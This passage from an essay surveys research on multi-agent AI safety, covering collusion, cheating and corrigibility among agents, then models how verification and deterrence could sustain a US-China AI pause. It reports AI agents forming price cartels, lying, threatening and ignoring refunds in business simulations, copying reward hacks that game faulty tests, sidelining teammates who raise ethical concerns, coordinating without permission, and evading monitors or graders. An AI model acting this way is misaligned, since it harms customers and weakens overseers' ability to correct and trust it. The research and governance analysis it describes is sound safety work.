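Anthropic later traced this kind of behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, and the lying, cartels, threats and unpaid refunds disappeared. This is useful evidence that a developer can reduce collusion by changing how it trains a model, but it is not a controlled experiment, because successive models also differ in other ways. The omitted training was also meant to protect the model from exploitation, and any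 agent that deals with strangers needs that protection.

The change may have been superficial. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs found that the model seemed to decline unethical actions to avoid the consequences. In one case it rejected a price agreement as risky and probably against the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had more often given ethical reasons. A model's written reasons may not be what drives its behavior, but an agent that avoids cartels only to avoid punishment might join one when it expects nobody to notice.

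The behaviour soon came back in Claude Fable 5, which was the only model to propose price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. In August, Claude Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). All these agents knew or could guess that they were in a simulation with no real customers, so they might behave better in a real business. But a developer that judges its models by their profits in such tests will tend to favour the ones that cheat.

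### Private channels between teammates

Sellers are supposed to compete, so collusion between them is at least easy to define. It is harder to recognise among agents that are supposed to work together. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, looked for it in teams that shared a goal, such as assigning software tasks or scheduling hospital patients. They gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that the pair use it to collude. They then compared these runs with runs that had no private channel, using two measures:

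- **Actions:** whether the pair came closer than their teammates to the best results each could have achieved.
- **Talk:** how collusive another language model judged the conversation to be, on a scale from 0 to 5.

Pairs gained an advantage with 11 of the 19 models, which Nakamura and colleagues call "unprompted collusion". If the channel had no effect, about half the models would still be expected to show some gain by chance, and the average gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The talk became more collusive by a clear but modest 0.51 points, but even this may overstate the problem. In a message the researchers present as an example, one agent does what most managers would call teamwork, telling another which task it is taking and suggesting that they avoid duplicating work.

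The results changed when the researchers told the pair to maximise their own joint reward. Pairs then gained an advantage with 15 of the 19 models, and the collusion score rose by at least a point, also with 15. Some pairs agreed to collude but then chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". The agents' positions also mattered in the hospital, where groups that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than groups of ordinary departments. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents collude spontaneously, but better evidence that many will collude after a small change to their instructions.

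### How cheating spreads

Agents that work together learn from one another, and they can pick up bad habits without agreeing to collude. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

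When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it.

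Rejecting a cheat did not stop others from copying it. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them then cheated. Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why they copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted. Even a rejected cheat, though, shows agents how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Both explanations are probably right, and because of the second, a reviewer should hide rejected cheats from other agents as well as mark them.

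The habit of cheating carried over to new tasks only in some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, 39% cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record did not mark any work as accepted. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds in networks where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they warned that the test was faulty. On a second problem, no agents cheated.

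In smaller teams, one warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Warnings therefore work best before a cheat has passed an official check.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the figures do not measure how often cheating would spread in ordinary work. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In another study that Vaid cites, however, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so not all Claude models are immune.

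### When an organisation behaves worse than its members

Dividing work among AI agents can also weaken ethical restraint. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. In ten, the agents acted as consultants advising clients on problems modelled on real cases of misconduct, and in the other two they built software. The teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics in every task.

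In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers, recognising this as predatory lending, and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed to find customers in low-income areas and offer them loans that would refinance automatically, and planned how to reduce scrutiny from regulators. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

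The agents reached this result without needing to conspire. Each specialist worked on its own part, such as a financial projection, and lost sight of the whole. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. Good coordination could make this worse, because a team that wants to finish quickly has a reason to leave out a member who objects.

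The difference between teams and single agents was much smaller for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in such work. It was also smaller for models from other developers, partly because their single agents scored lower on ethics. Although the result varies by model, it shows that a good score for a single agent is not enough to establish that a team of such agents is safe.

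### Three kinds of training, three hazards

Anderson concludes from such cases that a group does not necessarily share the safety properties of its members. For example, when an attacker splits a harmful task among several agents, a monitor that reads one agent's work at a time may miss the pattern. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents coordinated without permission, showed that such problems also arise outside the laboratory.

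Anderson also worries that many copies of one model could become dangerous at the same moment. One misleading message that they all read might be enough, even if they had no long-standing secret goal. Anderson's further claim that rogue groups will tend towards more ambitious goals is more speculative. Agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others, but Anderson acknowledges that the group in the Hugging Face case kept to a modest aim.

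Developers are beginning to train agents in groups, and Anderson describes a different hazard for each way of rewarding them:

- **Fully cooperative training** rewards agents for the group's success. It can teach them to defer to the group even when the group abandons its assigned task. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them readier to defer to other agents. Pressure to communicate briefly may also produce messages that people cannot follow.
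- **Credit-sharing training** rewards each agent for its apparent contribution. Agents then gain by claiming credit for others' work, letting others do the work, or hiding their own methods so that nobody can take the credit.
- **Competitive training** rewards agents for beating or outearning others. It can teach them to exploit rivals and to seek power over them. Agents that learn to resist manipulation may also become harder for their owners to correct.

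Anderson argues that adding a second model to penalise bad behaviour will not solve the problem. If collusion still earns more reward, training may teach agents to hide it from the grader. This danger is plausible but unmeasured, since developers have published little about how they train agents in groups. Of the three hazards, competition has the strongest evidence because of the changes between Claude models in Vending-Bench Arena.

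### Agents that accept shutdown alone but not together

A formal result supports the claim that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe as a group. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. In the "off-switch game", a model from 2017, an agent can act, wait for a person's approval or shut itself off. The agent is unsure whether its action would help or harm the person, so it can benefit from letting the person decide.

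This reason has limits if people make mistakes. Suppose the agent expects the action to be worth *μ* on average, with a variance of *σ*², and let *β* measure how often the person chooses badly. The agent then waits if

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*).

With a variance of 4 and *β* = 1, it waits if *μ* is between −2 and 2. If the person is less reliable, with *β* = 2, it waits only if *μ* is between −1 and 1.

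Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, add a second agent. In their example two countries have AI systems that respond to cyberattacks, and both systems detect the same threat. The first system's payoff comes first:

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

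If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting for approval and 4 by acting without it, so it waits. Each system is therefore corrigible when alone. Two working systems also do best if both wait. But if one expects the other to act, it gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting, so both acting is also an equilibrium.

The example shows only that the systems may act. It has the structure of a stag hunt, so the outcome depends on trust. If the first system thinks the second will wait with probability *p* and otherwise act, waiting is worth 2 + 4*p* and acting is worth 3 + *p*, so it should wait if *p* is above one third. Uncertainty about the other side makes human control harder to preserve, so a credible promise to wait helps.

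Two AI systems are safer if they can assure each other that they will wait for people. The same ability could let them agree to ignore people, but developers cannot solve this problem just by making agents worse at cooperating, because that would also make it harder for them to give such assurances.

### Rules enforced between agents

One remedy is to block harmful actions regardless of what the agents want. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tried this in *Guardrails Between Agents*, using a simulated town where ten agents could steal, assault, threaten and commit arson. Each action was a signed entry in a shared record, and software refused entries that broke the rules. In 18 runs under a total ban, the software refused 341 attempted crimes, and none succeeded.

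A total ban is easy to enforce if everyone trusts the enforcer, but rival developers may not. The researchers therefore divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the system and cheat. The dishonest host let 71 of its own side's crimes through, dismissed all 42 complaints against its agents and upheld all 55 of its false accusations. In a second version, each organisation checked the record itself, and an action went ahead only if the other organisations accepted it. The same cheating then led to no crimes and no false convictions. Two of the researchers designed the system being tested, and every agent ran on the same Grok model, but the second version's design is enough to explain why the host could no longer cheat.

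This remedy works best for actions that are always forbidden, such as theft. Software cannot block a price merely because it is high, and each step in a cartel may be legal on its own. Shared checking also protects only those who take part in it. If all three organisations had agreed to cheat a customer, none would have refused the entry. Customers or a regulator would need their own power to check the record and object.

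Simpler measures can help within a team. Nakamura and colleagues significantly reduced collusion by auditing the private channel, and limited the spread of false claims by having agents verify them. An owner of the whole team can do both, but agents from rival companies may have good reasons to keep some messages private.

### Sanctions

Where software cannot recognise a forbidden act in advance, a regulator can punish the pattern afterwards. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this on the kind of market division that language models had shown in 2024. Two firms each decided how much of two products to make, and collusion meant that each firm took over one product. The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

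1. The agents had no rules against collusion.
2. Their instructions included a written ban.
3. A program watched the public market data and imposed penalties under published rules. These rose from a warning through fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit to temporary exclusion from the market. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by returning to normal competition.

Strong or severe collusion occurred in 71% of runs without rules, 69% with a written ban and 24% with penalties. Severe collusion fell from 50% without rules to 5.6% with penalties. The agents were told to make a profit, and a ban without penalties did not make collusion less profitable.

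An important weakness of the experiment is that the program punished the same market-share patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. Agents that learned to avoid those patterns would have improved the score even if they had found another way to keep prices high. A better test would also measure what customers paid and use signs of collusion that the penalties did not target. In a companion paper with the same main title, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that such institutions are necessary because individually aligned agents can still drift into collusion. The experiment supports the value of penalties more than it supports that broader claim.

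Sanctions worked less well in the simulated town. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues allowed crimes and punished them afterwards, the typical offender committed another crime within an hour of simulated time. One agent, instructed in its profile to create conflict, committed 86% of the crimes and attacked agents who reported it. The other agents committed 11 crimes when the record made proof certain and 28 when proof depended on witnesses.

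The two results are compatible because a fine changes the best choice for an agent that wants profit but has little effect on an agent instructed to value conflict for its own sake. Sanctions are therefore more promising against ordinary cartels than against spiteful agents, for which prevention is safer.

### Diversity of models

Collusion is harder for agents that do not understand each other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language models failed to collude with simpler programs that learned prices by trial and error, because those programs could not interpret the language models' signals. Prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 rounds. Collusion also weakened with more sellers. Three patient language models raised prices 36% above the competitive level, but five raised them only 3%.

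These results may not extend to language models from different developers, which can all read the same signals and reason about the same market. Half the pairings in the sanctions experiment mixed models from different developers, and the researchers still treated collusion as a problem to solve there. Diversity is more clearly useful for oversight. Anderson recommends that a monitor come from a different model family than the agents it watches, so that the same flaw is less likely to affect both.

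Diversity can hinder useful cooperation, because agents that struggle to form a cartel may also struggle to agree on a safe pause. It is the right remedy where people want the agents to stay independent, as with competing sellers or an agent and its monitor, but a poor one where people need the agents to work together.

### Teaching agents to consider outsiders

A more direct approach is to change the agents' objectives. In the pricing example, each seller gains 2 when both move from the low price to the high one. Suppose customers together lose 6. If an agent gives that loss a weight of *α* relative to its own profit, the cartel is worth 2 − 6*α* to it. The agent will prefer competition if *α* is above one third, however good it is at keeping bargains. A developer could train agents to keep bargains without colluding by rewarding them for honouring fair deals in some settings and for refusing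 harmful ones in others, with outsiders' losses counted in the reward.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. The smaller ethical gap for Opus 4.5 teams and the honest behaviour of Opus 5.5 in Vaid's experiments suggest that a model's training can make it resist going along with a group, but neither experiment showed which training was responsible. The written ban failed, which suggests that telling agents about outsiders is not enough when their task rewards ignoring outsiders.

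An agent also has to find out who the outsiders are and what would harm them. Others can exploit its concern for outsiders, for example by inventing a victim to get out of a fair bargain. Nakamura and colleagues found that colluding agents often succeeded by presenting bad choices as being in others' interests. The agent therefore needs some way to check such claims.

Commercial pressure may be a bigger obstacle. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.8 was better aligned than its predecessors on Vending-Bench but performed worse. When an agent refuses to join a cartel, most of the benefit goes to customers, and the company using the agent gives up the profit from colluding. A developer that trains its agents to protect outsiders may lose business to one that does not, unless buyers demand such agents or regulators require them.

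## Whether cooperative mechanisms make restraint more stable alongside verification and deterrence

If the United States and China agreed to pause the development of more capable AI, each would fear that the other was continuing in secret. Neither promises nor skilful AI negotiators could remove that fear by themselves. A lasting pause needs a way to detect cheating and a response that makes cheating unattractive. Tools for cooperation can help if they make cheating easier to detect, speed up the response or make the pause worth more to both sides.

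No two countries have tried such a pause, so the evidence comes from formal models, the history of arms control and tests of individual tools. The pledges of 2026 do not limit how fast anyone may advance, and talks between the United States and China are at an early stage. In September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

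### A model of a pause between two rivals

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a pause could last if either side might cheat. The paper responds to a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its progress initially comes from adopting the leader's discoveries, and after the pause it has fewer and fewer left to adopt. If the follower advances in secret, the leader has those 12 months to respond.

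Each country chooses whether to pause or advance. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

The numbers combine the risk of catastrophe, the value of what survives and the cost of development. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks away. A joint pause carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a development cost of 0.2, so it is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each. A country that breaks away successfully gains full control but faces a 20% risk and a development cost of 0.8, so breaking away is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

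This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the pause fails without monitoring. With monitoring, a country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1 and waiting only 0.6. If *q* is the chance of discovery in time, cheating does not pay as long as

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which means that *q* must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

How much monitoring this takes depends on the length of the window for detection. If inspectors would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times per month, the chance that they uncover it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. For a 12-month window, *m* must be at least about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

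Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff, by 27*m* in the example. Before that reduction, the pause is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two limits on *m* meet when *w* is 0.383/(1.5/27), or 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

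### Why the pause runs out of time

In the model, both countries keep building data centres during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore moves faster, even though the leader is still as far ahead in capability.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain over racing |
|---|---|---|---|
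| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

At month 18.9, catch-up time falls below 6.89 months and the pact can no longer hold. A government that watched only the gap between the two countries' best models would get no warning of this.

Gan considers several ways to make the pact last longer. If both countries do the same safety research and let each other check it, the pause becomes safer, and cutting its risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6.8% keeps the pact workable until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the shortest workable window to 3.45 months, and the pact then holds at least until month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up, so the game no longer applies. Slow responses make the pact fail sooner, at month 14.8 if a country needs one month to restart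 after a discovery and at month 10.9 if it needs two.

Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, but that growth is the only thing that shortens the window during the pause. A pact that also froze the number of chips would keep the window from shortening, though it would cost both economies more and give inspectors more to check.

### How much weight the dates can bear

The dates are illustrations, and Gan notes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Modest changes to the example move the end of the pact a long way:

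| Change to the example | Last month in which the pact can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A secret programme by the leader also speeds up as computing power grows | 12.4 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never workable |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never workable |

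In the main example, only the follower's secret programme speeds up over time. If the leader's secret programme also speeds up, the follower has less time to respond to it, and the pact ends at month 12.4.

The assumed danger matters even more. The game uses milder risks than the rest of Gan's model, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the pact can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk instead, developers gain so little by avoiding it that the pact fails almost immediately. Such a pact therefore needs a risk high enough that developers want to avoid a race, but low enough that a leader would still restart if a rival cheated.

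Deterrence in the model also depends on governments weighing their options as Gan assumes. A 32% chance of discovery discourages a government that does, but a reckless one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require an *m* of about 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for.

Even when monitoring is affordable, both sides racing is still an equilibrium, so Gan's conditions make a pact possible but do not guarantee one. The model also covers only one round of decisions, and renewing the pact regularly could make cooperation easier. Gan leaves out false alarms, which could make cooperation harder.

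*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing endangers even the winner, for example through loss of control or a preventive war. In Gan's game, if the risk that comes with advancing alone rises from 20% to 40%, the payoff for doing so falls from 3.2 to 2.2, which is less than the 2.5 from a joint pause. The game then becomes a stag hunt, where neither side wants to cheat if it trusts the other to pause. Evidence of danger that convinces both governments could therefore do as much as inspections to support a pause.

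### Making cheating easier to detect

Halving the cost of monitoring helped the pact more than any other change Gan tried, and much of the research on verification could help lower that cost. Nobody has yet measured what it would cost to monitor a rival's AI programme well enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods based on controlling chips, assesses only their technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which could make up much of the cost.

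*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a way for an inspector to check what a training run did. The developer would regularly save copies of the model's internal settings and record which data it was using. The inspector could then repeat a few stretches of the training and see whether the results match. Because neither side will trust chips the other has supplied, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would still have to interpret the record, which provides raw evidence of how the chips were used.

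Both methods apply to computers that a country has declared. A government that wanted to cheat would probably use undeclared ones, which better checks on declared data centres would not reveal. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests looking for hidden sites with satellite images, analysis of power supplies and records of chip sales. According to Barnett, tools for monitoring chips exist only as prototypes and demonstrations. They would also have to withstand attacks by a state.

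A pause may also have to limit research, because better algorithms let a country do more with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use, and Scher warns that others may prove undesirable.

### When inspection reveals secrets

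Gan's monitoring cost includes the resources used but not the secrets an inspection might expose. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how its owner trains permitted ones, or where an attack would do the most damage. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten security.

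A simple extension of Gan's example shows how much this could matter. Suppose accepting inspections exposes secrets and so lowers each country's payoff by 0.3, whatever it does afterwards. The gain left to offset the burden of monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the shortest workable window rises from 6.89 to about 8.6 months. The pact then fails around month 12.

Verification that protects privacy would reduce this loss. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI inspectors could examine code inside a data centre and report only whether it complies, whereas a human inspector might remember or leak what they saw. The paper calls the idea speculative, and each side would need assurance that the inspector had no hidden loyalty to the other. Conditional disclosure between programs, discussed earlier, relies on a similar exchange, but the proofs that it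 works apply only to formal models.

### Commitments built into hardware

Checkable commitments could also make cheating harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals in which a large training run can start only after every party approves it with a cryptographic signature. A country then could not use its declared chips for a forbidden run without its rival's consent.

This resembles program equilibrium, except that players there can act only through the programs they submit. A government can also buy or build chips without the lock, so shared control would need a reliable count of chips.

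Hardware could also make the response faster. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a joint off-switch, and countries could agree in advance what each may do after a given kind of finding. In Gan's example, removing a one-month delay makes the pact last about four months longer. But an automatic response to a false alarm could end a pause that both sides were keeping. No pair of rival states has tested these proposals.

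### AI help in negotiation

AI mediators have been tested on people, though not on governments. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help groups find common ground. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains how it works:

1. Each participant writes down an opinion.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
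3. A second model predicts how the participants would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner.

Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 UK residents and that groups moved closer to agreement than in discussions without a mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements.

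Later studies looked at disputes in which each side wants something from the other. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than human novices did and suggested more trade-offs, but the evidence that they helped people reach better deals was only marginally significant. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI system prepared people for a negotiation about as well as human mediators did, by participants' own reports of trust and confidence. It was also better at working out what participants wanted, with an average error of 0.61 against the human mediators' 0.95.

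In Gan's terms, a good mediator could raise the value of a pause by finding trades both sides had missed. It might also help them settle on the cooperative equilibrium when each would otherwise expect the other to race. Neither effect makes secret cheating less tempting, so mediation complements monitoring but cannot replace it.

It is unclear whether these results would carry over to governments. The participants had little reason to lie about what they wanted, but a government may exaggerate its demands to get a better deal, and a mediator that takes those demands at face value will reward the exaggeration. A system that searches for statements people will endorse may also favour vague wording, which is a serious fault in a treaty that inspectors have to enforce. Each government would also want to know who had built the mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports a study of 1,850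 Germans suggesting that, even in domestic politics, some groups are much less willing than others to accept AI in this role.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A follower may want more than safety in return for staying behind. *The IAEA Solution*, the model of technology sharing mentioned earlier, explains why money may not be enough. If the leader makes regular payments, it can stop once the follower can no longer catch up. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the follower can take the money and race anyway. Sharing discoveries instead keeps the follower close enough to resume racing, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise.

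When being first is very valuable, such a deal works only if the gap between leader and follower is moderate. A leader that is far ahead has little need to bargain, while a follower that is close behind may prefer to keep racing. In the model, a deal can also survive when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

The main precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. The treaty does not fully explain this restraint, since many countries also rely on an ally's weapons for protection. Critics worry that civilian help has spread knowledge useful for building bombs.

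Sharing can narrow the gap between the two countries. In Gan's model, a narrower gap discourages the leader from cheating but also gives it less time to respond if the follower cheats. The countries can reduce this problem by sharing things such as new medicines or access to finished AI services, which would make the pause more valuable without speeding up the follower's research much. Safety methods are especially suitable, because the leader benefits when the follower uses them. In one version of the model, where the leader pauses alone for 12 months and the follower's programme stays dangerous until it is complete, the risk of catastrophe falls from 94% to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety.

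### Keeping discoveries from the follower

Governments can also try to widen the gap between the leader and the follower through export controls on chips and better security at AI companies. In Gan's model, halving the amount of the leader's knowledge that reaches the follower would raise catch-up time at the start of a pause from 12 to 14.9 months, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would raise it to 13.5 months. Neither figure includes the costs of such policies.

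A longer window helps a pause, but these limits could also backfire. A follower that can no longer copy the leader has more reason to build up its own research, which would continue when the leader stops. If the follower started at the same speed but got 41% of its progress from the leader instead of 81%, it would need only 7.6 months to catch up, and the pact would fail at month 2.5. Export controls may also leave the two sides with less to trade. They help a pause most when they keep chips where inspectors can count them, and least when they push a rival to develop its own supply.

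### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt can work, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. They expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with spying, move on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort.

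The threat of sabotage could support a pact by making it worse to be caught cheating. If sabotage lowered a cheater's payoff after discovery from 1 to 0.5 in Gan's example, the shortest workable window would fall from 6.89 to 5.4 months, which helps about as much as matched safety research. But sabotage that only undid the secret advance would hardly deter anyone, because the cheater would end up close to the 2.5 it could have had by complying.

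*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) attributes a similar objection to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The objection is that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still force a determined state to spend heavily on protection, and could steer it away from the most dangerous methods. This defends sabotage as a way to slow a race, a more modest aim than preventing one.

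Critics also doubt that rivals would know when to act. David Abecassis argues that once AI systems fully automate AI research, progress could happen within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the timeline at months to years, and that deterrence can work without precise limits. For example, the United States has never stated exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

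The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in another respect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize would justify a nuclear first strike. If the strike succeeds with probability π, costs *I* to carry out and brings retaliation worth *D* when it fails, the prize has to exceed

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

With *I* = 5 and *D* = 100, a strike that succeeds half the time is worthwhile if the prize exceeds 110. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, the prize has to exceed 950. The prospect of retaliation makes a first strike unattractive. But a country that won the AI race completely would leave nobody able to retaliate, so this restraint would disappear. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. MAIM, like a pact, then depends on whether rivals notice an advance in time to respond.

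Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a path to cooperation. States that fear sabotage have a reason to accept inspections, which can show that a data centre runs only ordinary services. This is plausible, but the threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to refuse, because a rival could use an inspection report's details of where the chips are and how they are cooled to plan an attack. Governments could limit this danger by forbidding attacks on inspected sites as long as inspectors find no violation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept carefully designed deterrence as a complement to cooperation but warn that it may become unstable as sabotage gets harder.

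### Restraint with resilience

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM is dangerous and not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know for certain when its rival was about to cross a critical line, so each would grow more suspicious of the other and might attack by mistake.

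Mazarr proposes that the two countries gather better intelligence, keep up in AI development and promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Above all, Mazarr wants them to make their societies harder to harm, for example by strengthening cybersecurity, protecting power grids and preparing to operate when systems fail. The goal is for each country to be able to withstand an attack and respond to it.

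Resilience would help a pact by making a secret advance less rewarding. If it lowered the payoff of a successful breakaway from 3.2 to 2.9 in Gan's example, the shortest workable window would fall to about 4.3 months. If the payoff fell below 2.5, nobody would gain by cheating, and the pact would need no monitoring.

Other parts of the plan conflict with a pause. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make chips harder to count. Continued investment would also add to the computing power available for a secret programme. Strengthening hospitals, power grids and known data centres would give much of the protection without hiding anything from inspectors.

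Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about how suddenly a decisive advantage could appear. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, which would give countries time to adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that automated research could quickly produce an overwhelming lead. Resilience is worth having in either case, but it may not be enough if Hendrycks and colleagues are right.

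### Promising not to use an advantage

Restraint can also mean promising not to abuse a lead in AI. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A credible promise might discourage rivals from starting a war to prevent an American lead.

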